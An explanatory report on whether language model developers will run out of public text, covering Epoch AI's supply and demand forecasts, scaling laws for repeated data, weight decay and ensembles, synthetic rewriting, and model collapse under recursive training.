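# The data wall and the ways past it: repeated text, synthetic data and other sources

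## Counting the public text that is left

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the public web, adjusting it step by step to improve its predictions. Much of the progress since the late 2010s has come from using bigger models, more chips and more text. Factories can make more chips, but people add to the public web far more slowly than developers have been enlarging their training sets. The point where the supply of public text runs out is informally called the "data wall". How much this matters depends on how well repeated text, text written by models and other kinds of data can replace new human writing.

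Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its size is how many it has. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Unique tokens are the tokens in the training set counted once, however many epochs training lasts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in FLOP.

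### Why more compute calls for more text

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for loss to the results of many training runs. It is now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of unique tokens, each seen once. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, a and b from their runs. The term with N is the loss added by having too small a model, and the term with D is the loss added by having too little text.

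Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed C has to trade model size against text. The loss is lowest where aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. Since a and b are close to each other, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives D = sqrt(20C/6), so the text a developer wants grows with the square root of compute, or tenfold for a hundredfold increase in compute.

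### The supply

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares this demand with an estimate of the supply. The researchers were at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and in 2024 they rewrote the paper with a different method and much later dates for when the data would run out.

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the 2024 version starts from Google's index. It takes 100 words whose frequency is known from a large sample of web text and uses the number of results Google reports for each to estimate the size of the index. For example, a word that occurs on one page in a thousand and returns 250 million results implies an index of 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes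 of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes.

Multiplying 250 billion by 7,000 and dividing by 4 gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from its whole range, and the ranges extend further above these values than below them. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, the authors also estimated the total text internet users have produced over the years. That gave 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes all the text search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit.

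This raw count needs adjusting for quality and repetition. Much web text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without much harm to the model. The low end matches an experiment in which about a tenth of the raw crawl gave the best results. Repetition raises the count, because developers can train on the same text for several epochs. Villalobos and colleagues put this gain at up to fivefold, since reaching the theoretical maximum of fifteenfold would take an impractical number of passes.

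A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and allowing for repetition triples that to 300 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave this as their headline figure, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, in the summary published with the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*. The figure is for effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss, and the number of distinct good tokens is several times smaller. The authors expected the web's text to grow by between 0% and 10% a year, which brings the effective stock to around 400 trillion by the time demand reaches it.

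### When demand meets it

To estimate demand, the authors fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. Meta's Llama 3, among the largest with a disclosed figure in early 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, 15 trillion would become 400 trillion in ln(400/15)/ln 2.4, or about 3.75 years, at the start of 2028. From Epoch's rounder baseline of 10 trillion, it would take 4.2 years.

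Projecting dataset size from compute gives nearly the same result. Epoch expected the largest training run to reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, and sqrt(20 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) is about 4.1 × 10^14, or 410 trillion tokens. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because growing compute drove the growth of training sets. But the compute projection has the advantage of allowing for a slowdown in chips and electricity, and Epoch gave the two projections equal weight. Its median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

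The calculation from compute assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers use far more. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one with fewer parameters on more text than that ratio implies, which is called overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, a reasonable guess. For a given amount of compute, it multiplies the text needed by the square root of five, about 2.2, because the model shrinks as the text grows. That is a little less than one year's growth at the old rate, so the shortage arrives about a year sooner, in 2027. Hundredfold overtraining multiplies the text by ten and moves the date to 2025.

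Models could keep improving for a while after developers had used all the text. A developer could add parameters while keeping the text fixed, which would shrink the A/N^a term and leave B/D^b unchanged. The authors calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens of text, this could improve models as much as up to two more orders of magnitude of well-balanced scaling. It would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and they expected it to sustain three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau.

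The forecast can also be used to calculate how long a larger supply would delay the shortage. If training sets start at D0 tokens and grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach a supply S after ln(S/D0)/ln 2.4 years. A supply k times larger therefore delays the shortage by ln k / ln 2.4 years, whatever the value of S. Doubling the supply delays it by 0.8 years, and a tenfold increase delays it by 2.6 years.

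Errors in the count therefore matter little. The authors queried Google through a tool that returned about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, but a factor of two moves the date by less than ten months. Even the full 95% interval for the indexed web, which spans a factor of sixteen, corresponds to a difference of only 3.2 years. These time differences assume that the old growth rate continues, and they would be considerably longer or shorter if it did not.

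### How the forecast has fared

The 2022 version was much more pessimistic. It treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. By Villalobos and colleagues' later account, it predicted that developers would have used all of this by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web text turned out to match or beat curated text as training material, which raised the stock about fivefold, and allowing for repeated use of the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. The thirtyfold increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens adds 3.9 years on the yardstick, almost exactly the gap between 2024 and 2028. The change in what counts as usable text is therefore enough to explain the whole shift in the date, and another such change could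 move it again in either direction.

Estimates of how much public text is left still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens, with training sets approaching that limit. This matches Epoch's first estimate but is only 2% of its later figure for the indexed web. It looks too low as a limit on training, since Llama 3 had already passed it in 2024. It may be a fair count of the best text, in which case the 300 trillion figure would also include text of acceptable quality, some of it used several times in training.

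For a year after the revision, demand for text kept to the trend. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, used 36 trillion tokens according to Epoch AI's table of training sets, 2.4 times what Llama 3 had used a year earlier. Then the disclosed totals stopped growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, and the model page for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives more than 35 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion for NVIDIA's model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports only 20 trillion for a much larger one. On the old trend, the largest sets would have held about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026.

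Not all of this text was written by people. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection for which the developers had generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

Training sets grew about 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3 to LongCat-2.0. If that is the current rate, a tenfold supply would last 5.7 years instead of 2.6, and training sets would not reach 400 trillion tokens until around 2032, at the far end of Epoch's range. But Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives a rate of 3.7-fold a year, at which the same supply would last only 1.8 years. The higher rate deserves less weight for now because the table behind it ends in August 2025, mixes word counts with token counts, and includes an outlier of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with no basis shown.

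The disclosed figures come mostly from developers who release their models for anyone to download. The companies with the strongest models seldom publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, its active parameters, on any one token. Applied to the active parameters, the 6ND rule puts its training compute near 10^25 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the level at which Epoch expected the stock to run out. Runs of this size are too small to establish what happens at the largest scales.

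Developers overtrain far more than Epoch assumed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models have about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Its underlying table lists Llama 3-70B at 214 tokens per parameter and Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 484 per active parameter. If developers overtrained their largest models twentyfold, the shortage would come in 2026 by the same square-root arithmetic. That seems unlikely, because overtraining adds the most compute to the models that already need the most, and Villalobos and colleagues noted that models near the frontier tend to be overtrained less.

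It is hard to say why the totals levelled off. Developers may have run short of text worth adding, or they may have found better uses for their compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the large companies are spending heavily on experiments to make training more efficient. It also says that xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This favours the second explanation, although the Grok 4 result would also be expected if the additional text was poor. Some researchers still take the limit seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the data wall first among potential bottlenecks and cites Epoch's 2024 revision for the timing.

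Capability has kept rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, a score of 140 and puts the gap between the later o3 and GPT-5 at around 7 points. Newer models have followed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models then at the top of the index were among the six. If the 2022 forecast is read as predicting a stall by the middle of the decade, the continued rise counts against it. The rise barely tests the 2024 forecast, whose median date is still more than a year away. The index also can't show why capability rose. Scores would rise in the same way whether the leading companies still had fresh text to add, were relying on repeated and synthetic text, or had improved their methods enough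 to need less text of any kind.

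## Repeating the text: how often, and with what settings

Epoch's estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for training on the same text more than once. Until 2023, most developers of large language models made a single pass through their training sets, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much models gain from repeated text. The team trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes through the data.

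### What another pass is worth

The main comparison varied the number of unique tokens while keeping the model's size and the total number of training tokens fixed. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs, or passes, over 44 billion unique tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. On 19 language tasks, 4.2-billion-parameter models did about equally well with up to four epochs, and worse with more. Four epochs has since become a common rule of thumb.

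To predict the effect of other numbers of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with effective data, D':

D' = U + U R*(1 - e^(-R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction d less than the one before, so the passes together are worth U + (1-d)U + (1-d)^2 U + .... R* stands for (1-d)/d, and the exponential closely approximates the sum when d is small. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave an R* of 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

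With R* rounded to 15, a developer who has 100 billion unique tokens gains the equivalent of 97 billion fresh tokens from the second pass, 38 billion from the sixteenth and 8 billion from the fortieth.

| Epochs | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Delay to the shortage | Delay beyond Epoch's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 372 billion | 1.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 16 | 1,050 billion | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
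| 40 | 1,490 billion | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| No limit | 1,600 billion | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |

The third column gives the delay in years, calculated as before with ln k / ln 2.4. Epoch's date of 2028 already includes a threefold allowance for repetition, so the last column removes that allowance to avoid counting repetition twice. Four epochs would then delay the shortage by only about three months beyond Epoch's date, and sixteen by well over a year. For a model of the same size, however, sixteen epochs take 16 times the compute of a single pass.

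### When repetition does harm

The formula levels off at a ceiling and never turns down, so it can't represent overfitting. After enough passes, a model starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on that text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this repeatedly. In one 44-epoch run, loss turned upward midway through training and ended far above the formula's prediction.

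In the journal version, also titled *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) explain that they excluded most runs in which loss rose from the fit, because the formula assumes that loss only falls as epochs increase. The higher rows of the table therefore describe training in which loss does not rise. The researchers expected that better regularization, meaning settings that limit overfitting, could prevent the rise.

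Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P R N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. This penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a bigger model overfits sooner on the same text. The fitted value of P was 0.023. Three repeats add about 0.003 to the loss of a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, which is hardly noticeable, but 0.07 to the loss of a model with as many parameters as unique tokens.

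On the runs with more than one epoch, this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's. It also fits Muennighoff's own published runs better, at 94% compared with 87%. A fuller version with four fitted constants fits better still, and in that version the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats.

### Weight decay and ensembles

Overfitting depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, so it is harder for the model to memorise details found in only a few documents. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1.

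The usual weight decay is far too low when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual setting, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each model. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and above. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

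Kim and colleagues got below that limit of 3.43 with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the documents, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. The team estimated that with unlimited models of unlimited size, the loss would be so low that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That is worth 1.9 years on the yardstick, but the estimate comes from extrapolated limits, and no trained model has reached that loss. More practically, a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

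Other teams have confirmed the value of strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by tuning the same three settings. Also training the model on text with random tokens masked brought a further gain, which they estimated was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

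When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty constant P fell by about 70%, but loss in single-epoch training rose at every level of compute. They calculated that with 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting would give lower loss only above about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. This is roughly 170 times the compute needed to train a model with 20 tokens per parameter for one pass over the same text.

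Weight decay also changes the estimate of R*. Refitting Muennighoff's formula to Lovelace's runs gives an R* of 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14 with strong weight decay. The value of a few repeats is much better established than the value of many. With an R* of 7.8, four epochs of 100 billion tokens are still worth about 349 billion fresh tokens, but the ceiling drops from 1,600 billion to 880 billion.

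The best weight decay depends on the model size, the amount of unique text and the number of epochs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) reports the best settings for 110 combinations of the three. In its fit, doubling the epochs raises the best weight decay by 58%, doubling the parameters raises it by 32%, and doubling the unique text lowers it by 45%. The thirtyfold increase in Kim's experiments therefore suits models that are very large for their text, and would be a poor default for a developer who still has plenty of text.

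Baron and colleagues also found that, on small datasets, Lovelace's law predicts that extra compute eventually makes the loss worse, even when it is used in the best way. They attribute this partly to Lovelace's use of the same weight decay at every size. With 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed weight decay reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. Setting weight decay and learning rate by size and adding ensembles brought the loss below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. Without ensembles, adjusting the settings only delayed the rise in loss.

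### Larger models or more epochs

A developer with a fixed amount of text can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting more of it into epochs. Their law discounts excess parameters in the same way as repeated text, but the fitted constant was 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for text, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than repeated text does. They checked this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 6.34 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, lower than the 2.376 reached by a model with 8.67 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs.

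Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite. They trained one model with the parameter count and number of epochs that are optimal under each law, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The model based on Muennighoff's law had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs and reached a perplexity of 19.34. The one based on Lovelace's law had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs and reached 17.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is again better. With half the compute, the settings from Muennighoff's law had given a perplexity of 18.65, so doubling the compute under that law made the result worse.

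The penalty term explains why training for fewer epochs can work better. Compute is proportional to parameters times epochs times unique tokens, so for a fixed text and budget, parameters times epochs is also fixed. The penalty depends on parameters times repeats, and the number of repeats is the number of epochs minus one. Parameters times repeats therefore equals the fixed product minus the parameter count, so a larger model has a smaller penalty at the same compute. By the simple formula, the penalty is about 0.26 for the 950-million-parameter model and 0.20 for the 2.2-billion-parameter one. If the larger model had also run for 7 epochs, which would have taken more compute, its penalty would have been about 0.6.

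In an appendix, Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to the Chinchilla constants used in Muennighoff's law. Muennighoff's team took these from a fit to DeepMind's runs instead of their own. The constants explain only 71% of the variation in the team's single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Refitting them to the team's own runs raises this to 99%. The discount on excess parameters then nearly disappears, as its constant rises from 5.3 to over 3,000, and the law's optimum shifts to larger models trained for fewer epochs.

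This convincingly explains why the formulas disagree, but the measured result at 25 billion tokens still stands, and the appendix doesn't address it. The two tests also covered different conditions. Muennighoff's models had three or four unique tokens per parameter, while Lovelace's had about half a token or less. Lovelace's simple formula predicts that overfitting would add nearly the same amount to both of Muennighoff's models, within about 0.002. The case for larger models is therefore strongest where parameters outnumber tokens. The only direct comparison with several tokens per parameter favours more epochs, though it is one pair of models with a small gap between them.

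Weight decay also affects how many times to repeat the data. For 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, Lovelace's law predicts that the best setup is 5 billion parameters and 2 epochs with ordinary weight decay, but 2.5 billion parameters and 4 epochs with strong weight decay. The smaller model did better, with a perplexity of 16.63 against 18.16.

### Larger models and mixed training sets

The four-epoch rule may depend on the size of the model and its training set. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis kept the form of Muennighoff's formula but let R* vary between models. Across models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, they found that R* falls as the model grows and as unique tokens per parameter increase. Extrapolating from this trend, they concluded that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters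 with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models and larger training sets call for fewer.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the study's fitted constants put R* at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. An R* of 2 means that a text can never be worth more than three times its length of new text, however often the model trains on it. Epoch's threefold allowance would then be the upper limit for a 3-billion-parameter model and too high for any larger one. But 3 billion parameters is five times the size of the largest model in the study, and the leading models are far larger still, so these estimates are extrapolations.

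Qin and colleagues made a similar projection for rewriting, in which a model restates the documents in another form. They expect rewriting to stop helping at about 7 billion parameters, or at four times the Chinchilla amount of text. Their rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the projection is weak evidence about what a much stronger one could do.

Qin's law and Lovelace's also differ on overtrained models. As unique text per parameter increases, the best number of epochs for a given model falls under Qin's law but rises under Lovelace's, where the penalty for repetition shrinks. The difference matters because overtraining is now common.

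Developers often repeat only the scarce part of a training set, such as mathematics or a less common language, and mix it with plentiful web text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models this way at Apple and found that the scarce part could usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times, because the fresh text around it limits overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before that point. They also found that loosening the quality filter can work better than repeating the data more. After 30 billion tokens of training, a set drawn from roughly the top tenth of documents gave a loss of 2.33, while repeating only the top hundredth gave 2.80.

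A number of passes over the data that works well for a small model can be too many for a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) tested this on Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text that made up 80% of the training tokens. Sixteen passes beat eight for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million, eight passes beat sixteen in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss, and used half as many training tokens.

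All these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of the leading models. The largest runs, Muennighoff's, used about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimated training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kim's experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 33 trillion used to train that model.

The largest gains from strong weight decay and ensembles appeared where compute was far more abundant relative to text than in Epoch's forecast for 2028. That forecast has demand of about 400 trillion tokens against roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, or about four passes. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that averaging two models starts to help at about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 trillion unique tokens, that is 5.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about a hundred times the largest run Epoch expected in 2028.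 However, the rule was fitted to at most 400 million tokens and may not hold at that size.

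## Training on machine-written text, and the risk of model collapse

Once repeating the training text further adds little, a developer can have a model write new text, known as synthetic data. In rewriting, the model turns a human document into another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In free generation, the model starts from a topic or a few keywords and writes a new document, often in the style of a textbook. In checked generation, a program tests each output, for example by running code or recomputing an answer, and discards whatever fails. Rewriting is the closest substitute for repetition because it draws on the same stock of human documents.

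### Rewriting without a stronger model

In most experiments, the rewriter was trained on far more text than the model it is meant to help, so any gain may come from the rewriter's extra knowledge. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of that advantage. They trained a rewriter with as many parameters as the model it was meant to help, using one pass over 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. To teach it the task, they then trained it on a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 of the documents, about 7 million tokens in all. The rewriter went through the 5 billion tokens repeatedly, turning documents into mathematical explanations, question lists, tables and tutorials.

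The team then trained new models on mixtures of human text and rewrites, and counted the compute used for rewriting toward each model's budget. The human text could repeat, but no model was trained on the same rewrite twice. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from the equivalent of three passes over the human text to 24. Under the study's compute formula, the best mixture works out to 2.4 passes over the human text and about 2 billion tokens of rewrites at the smallest budget, and 4.7 passes and 58 billion tokens of rewrites at the largest. Nearly all the extra compute therefore went into rewrites, while the number of passes stayed close to the four-epoch rule.

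Roberts and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict one byte of text. At the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on human text overfitted badly and finished at 1.512, though its best checkpoint had reached 1.241. The best mixture reached about 1.165. Mixtures were better at every budget on mathematics and code, but on question answering human text alone was better up to a budget of six passes.

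The human-only runs might have done better with other settings. The team took its settings from a search on a small model trained only once on its text, and strong weight decay can delay overfitting considerably. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, did tune weight decay and epochs for their human-only baseline, and adding rewrites still helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. Expanding each document into a long "megadoc", with model-written reasoning inserted between its parts, raised the figure to 1.80 times. At the old growth rate of training sets, these gains would delay the shortage by about five and eight months respectively. However, the experiment used only 200 million tokens of human text, and the rewrites came from an outside model with 8 billion parameters.

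### How a rewrite can help without adding facts

A rewriter trained on the same 5 billion tokens can add almost no information that they don't already contain. The gain most likely arises because a model learns only part of what a text contains in one pass. A model trained again on the same sentence can lower its loss by memorising the exact words, but this helps less when the sentence is reworded, so the model has to learn what the versions have in common.

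Kim's team also found that rewrites helped more when placed before the original document. They suspect that predicting a detailed original from a vaguer restatement teaches the model more because it is harder.

The quality of the rewrites in Roberts's experiment fits this explanation. Two language models compared them with rewrites by SmolLM2, a small public model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter rewriter won only 39% of these comparisons, and the smaller ones did worse. Even so, the models trained on mixtures consistently outperformed their own rewriters. The 7 million tokens of examples from the stronger model may have carried over some knowledge, but they equal only about 0.1% of the human text.

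### When human text is plentiful

Roberts and colleagues also trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 FLOP, this time with as much human text as it could use and with SmolLM2 as the rewriter. Rewrites made up 32% of its training text, the share their formula predicted would be best. Its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte over 16 collections of text, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on human text alone. This counts against the projection by Qin and colleagues that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

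The result is not a refutation. The largest gain was on code, where loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, and SmolLM2 had seen far more code than the human text contained. Code accounts for a third of the average improvement. On Wikipedia the gain was about 1%, and on two samples of ordinary web pages the mixture did very slightly worse. With 10^22 FLOP, a model of this size can be trained on only about 75 billion tokens, or three to four per parameter. Qin's law predicts that rewriting helps least when a model has many tokens per parameter, so the run did not test that prediction.

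Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found a similar best share in a much larger set of runs. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web and synthetic text, and the best share of rewrites settled near 30%. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewrites alone were no better than web text. Part of the gain probably came from the rewriter cleaning up the web text, which was an unfiltered crawl. A bigger rewriter didn't help beyond a certain point, as rewrites from a model with 70 billion parameters were no better than those from one with 8 billion.

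The 30% and 71% figures differ largely because the rewrites replaced different kinds of text. In Kang's runs and Roberts's 22-billion-parameter run, they replaced fresh human text. In the case with only 5 billion human tokens and a large training budget, they replaced further repeats of the same text, which were worth much less than fresh text.

Some developers train models without any raw human text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on filtered human text, but 4.7 points lower than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models had supplied examples for SYNTH, so the results show how compactly a model can pass on knowledge more than how much a model could learn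 from the articles alone.

### How models collapse

All these experiments trained one new model, or at most a rewriter and its successor. If each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, small losses can add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models first lose rare content, and later their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

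The main cause of model collapse is sampling error, since any finite sample leaves out some rare cases. A model may also be too limited to represent the original data exactly, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. These errors compound from one generation of models to the next.

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on, the curves tend to get narrower. This happens because the spread of a sample around its own average is slightly smaller than its spread around the true average. With n numbers, the expected variance of the fitted curve is (n - 1)/n times that of the curve before it. For 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value.

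The standard correction divides by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that this keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. A typical run still loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while a few runs whose variance grows keep the average constant. The number of generations until collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size.

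Rare words disappear in the same way. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly writes a new corpus of the same length. There is a 37% chance that the new corpus won't contain the word, in which case no later generation can recover it. A word that occurs ten times has less than a 0.01% chance of disappearing in the first generation. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

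Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every block of 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when they kept none of the human text, but the model got only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it. Given a passage about church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

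The way the team generated text probably sped up the decline. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual text from the start. In another group's later experiments, loss also rose faster when the models favoured their most probable words.

### Adding to human text or replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that each generation's text replaces the last, since new pages on the web are mostly added to the old ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they compared the two cases using language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Loss rose steadily when each generation's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it.

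A simple mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data from the one before, shows why. If new data replace the old, each generation adds one unit of squared error, for a total of 100 after 100 generations. If data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set and adds 1/i^2 units. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. This limit depends on keeping the human data. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, generation i adds 1/i units, and the total reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps rising.

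The experiment used stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of human text. The stories use a small vocabulary and contain few rare facts, so the experiment had little chance of detecting the kind of loss that Shumailov's team expected to appear first.

Bounded error can still be higher than it would be without synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a similar mathematical model with a fixed share p of synthetic data. For large training sets, its error is approximately

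error = s^2 d/n + p^2 c^2

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of quantities to estimate, s^2 the noise in the data, and c^2 a measure of how far the synthetic source departs from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so beyond some point a larger training set no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that this can happen with as little as 1% synthetic data. But the second term is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so it is 0.01% of c^2 when the share is 1% and 9% of c^2 when the share is 30%.

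The result is most discouraging for a developer with unlimited human data, who could have had an error close to zero. For someone with a fixed number h of human examples, the same formula supports adding some synthetic data. If the synthetic examples come from an outside source and are no noisier, raising their share to p lowers the first term by p s^2 d/h and adds p^2 c^2 to the error. A small enough p therefore always lowers the total error. The scarcer the human data, the larger the share worth adding, which agrees with the pattern in Kang's and Roberts's experiments.

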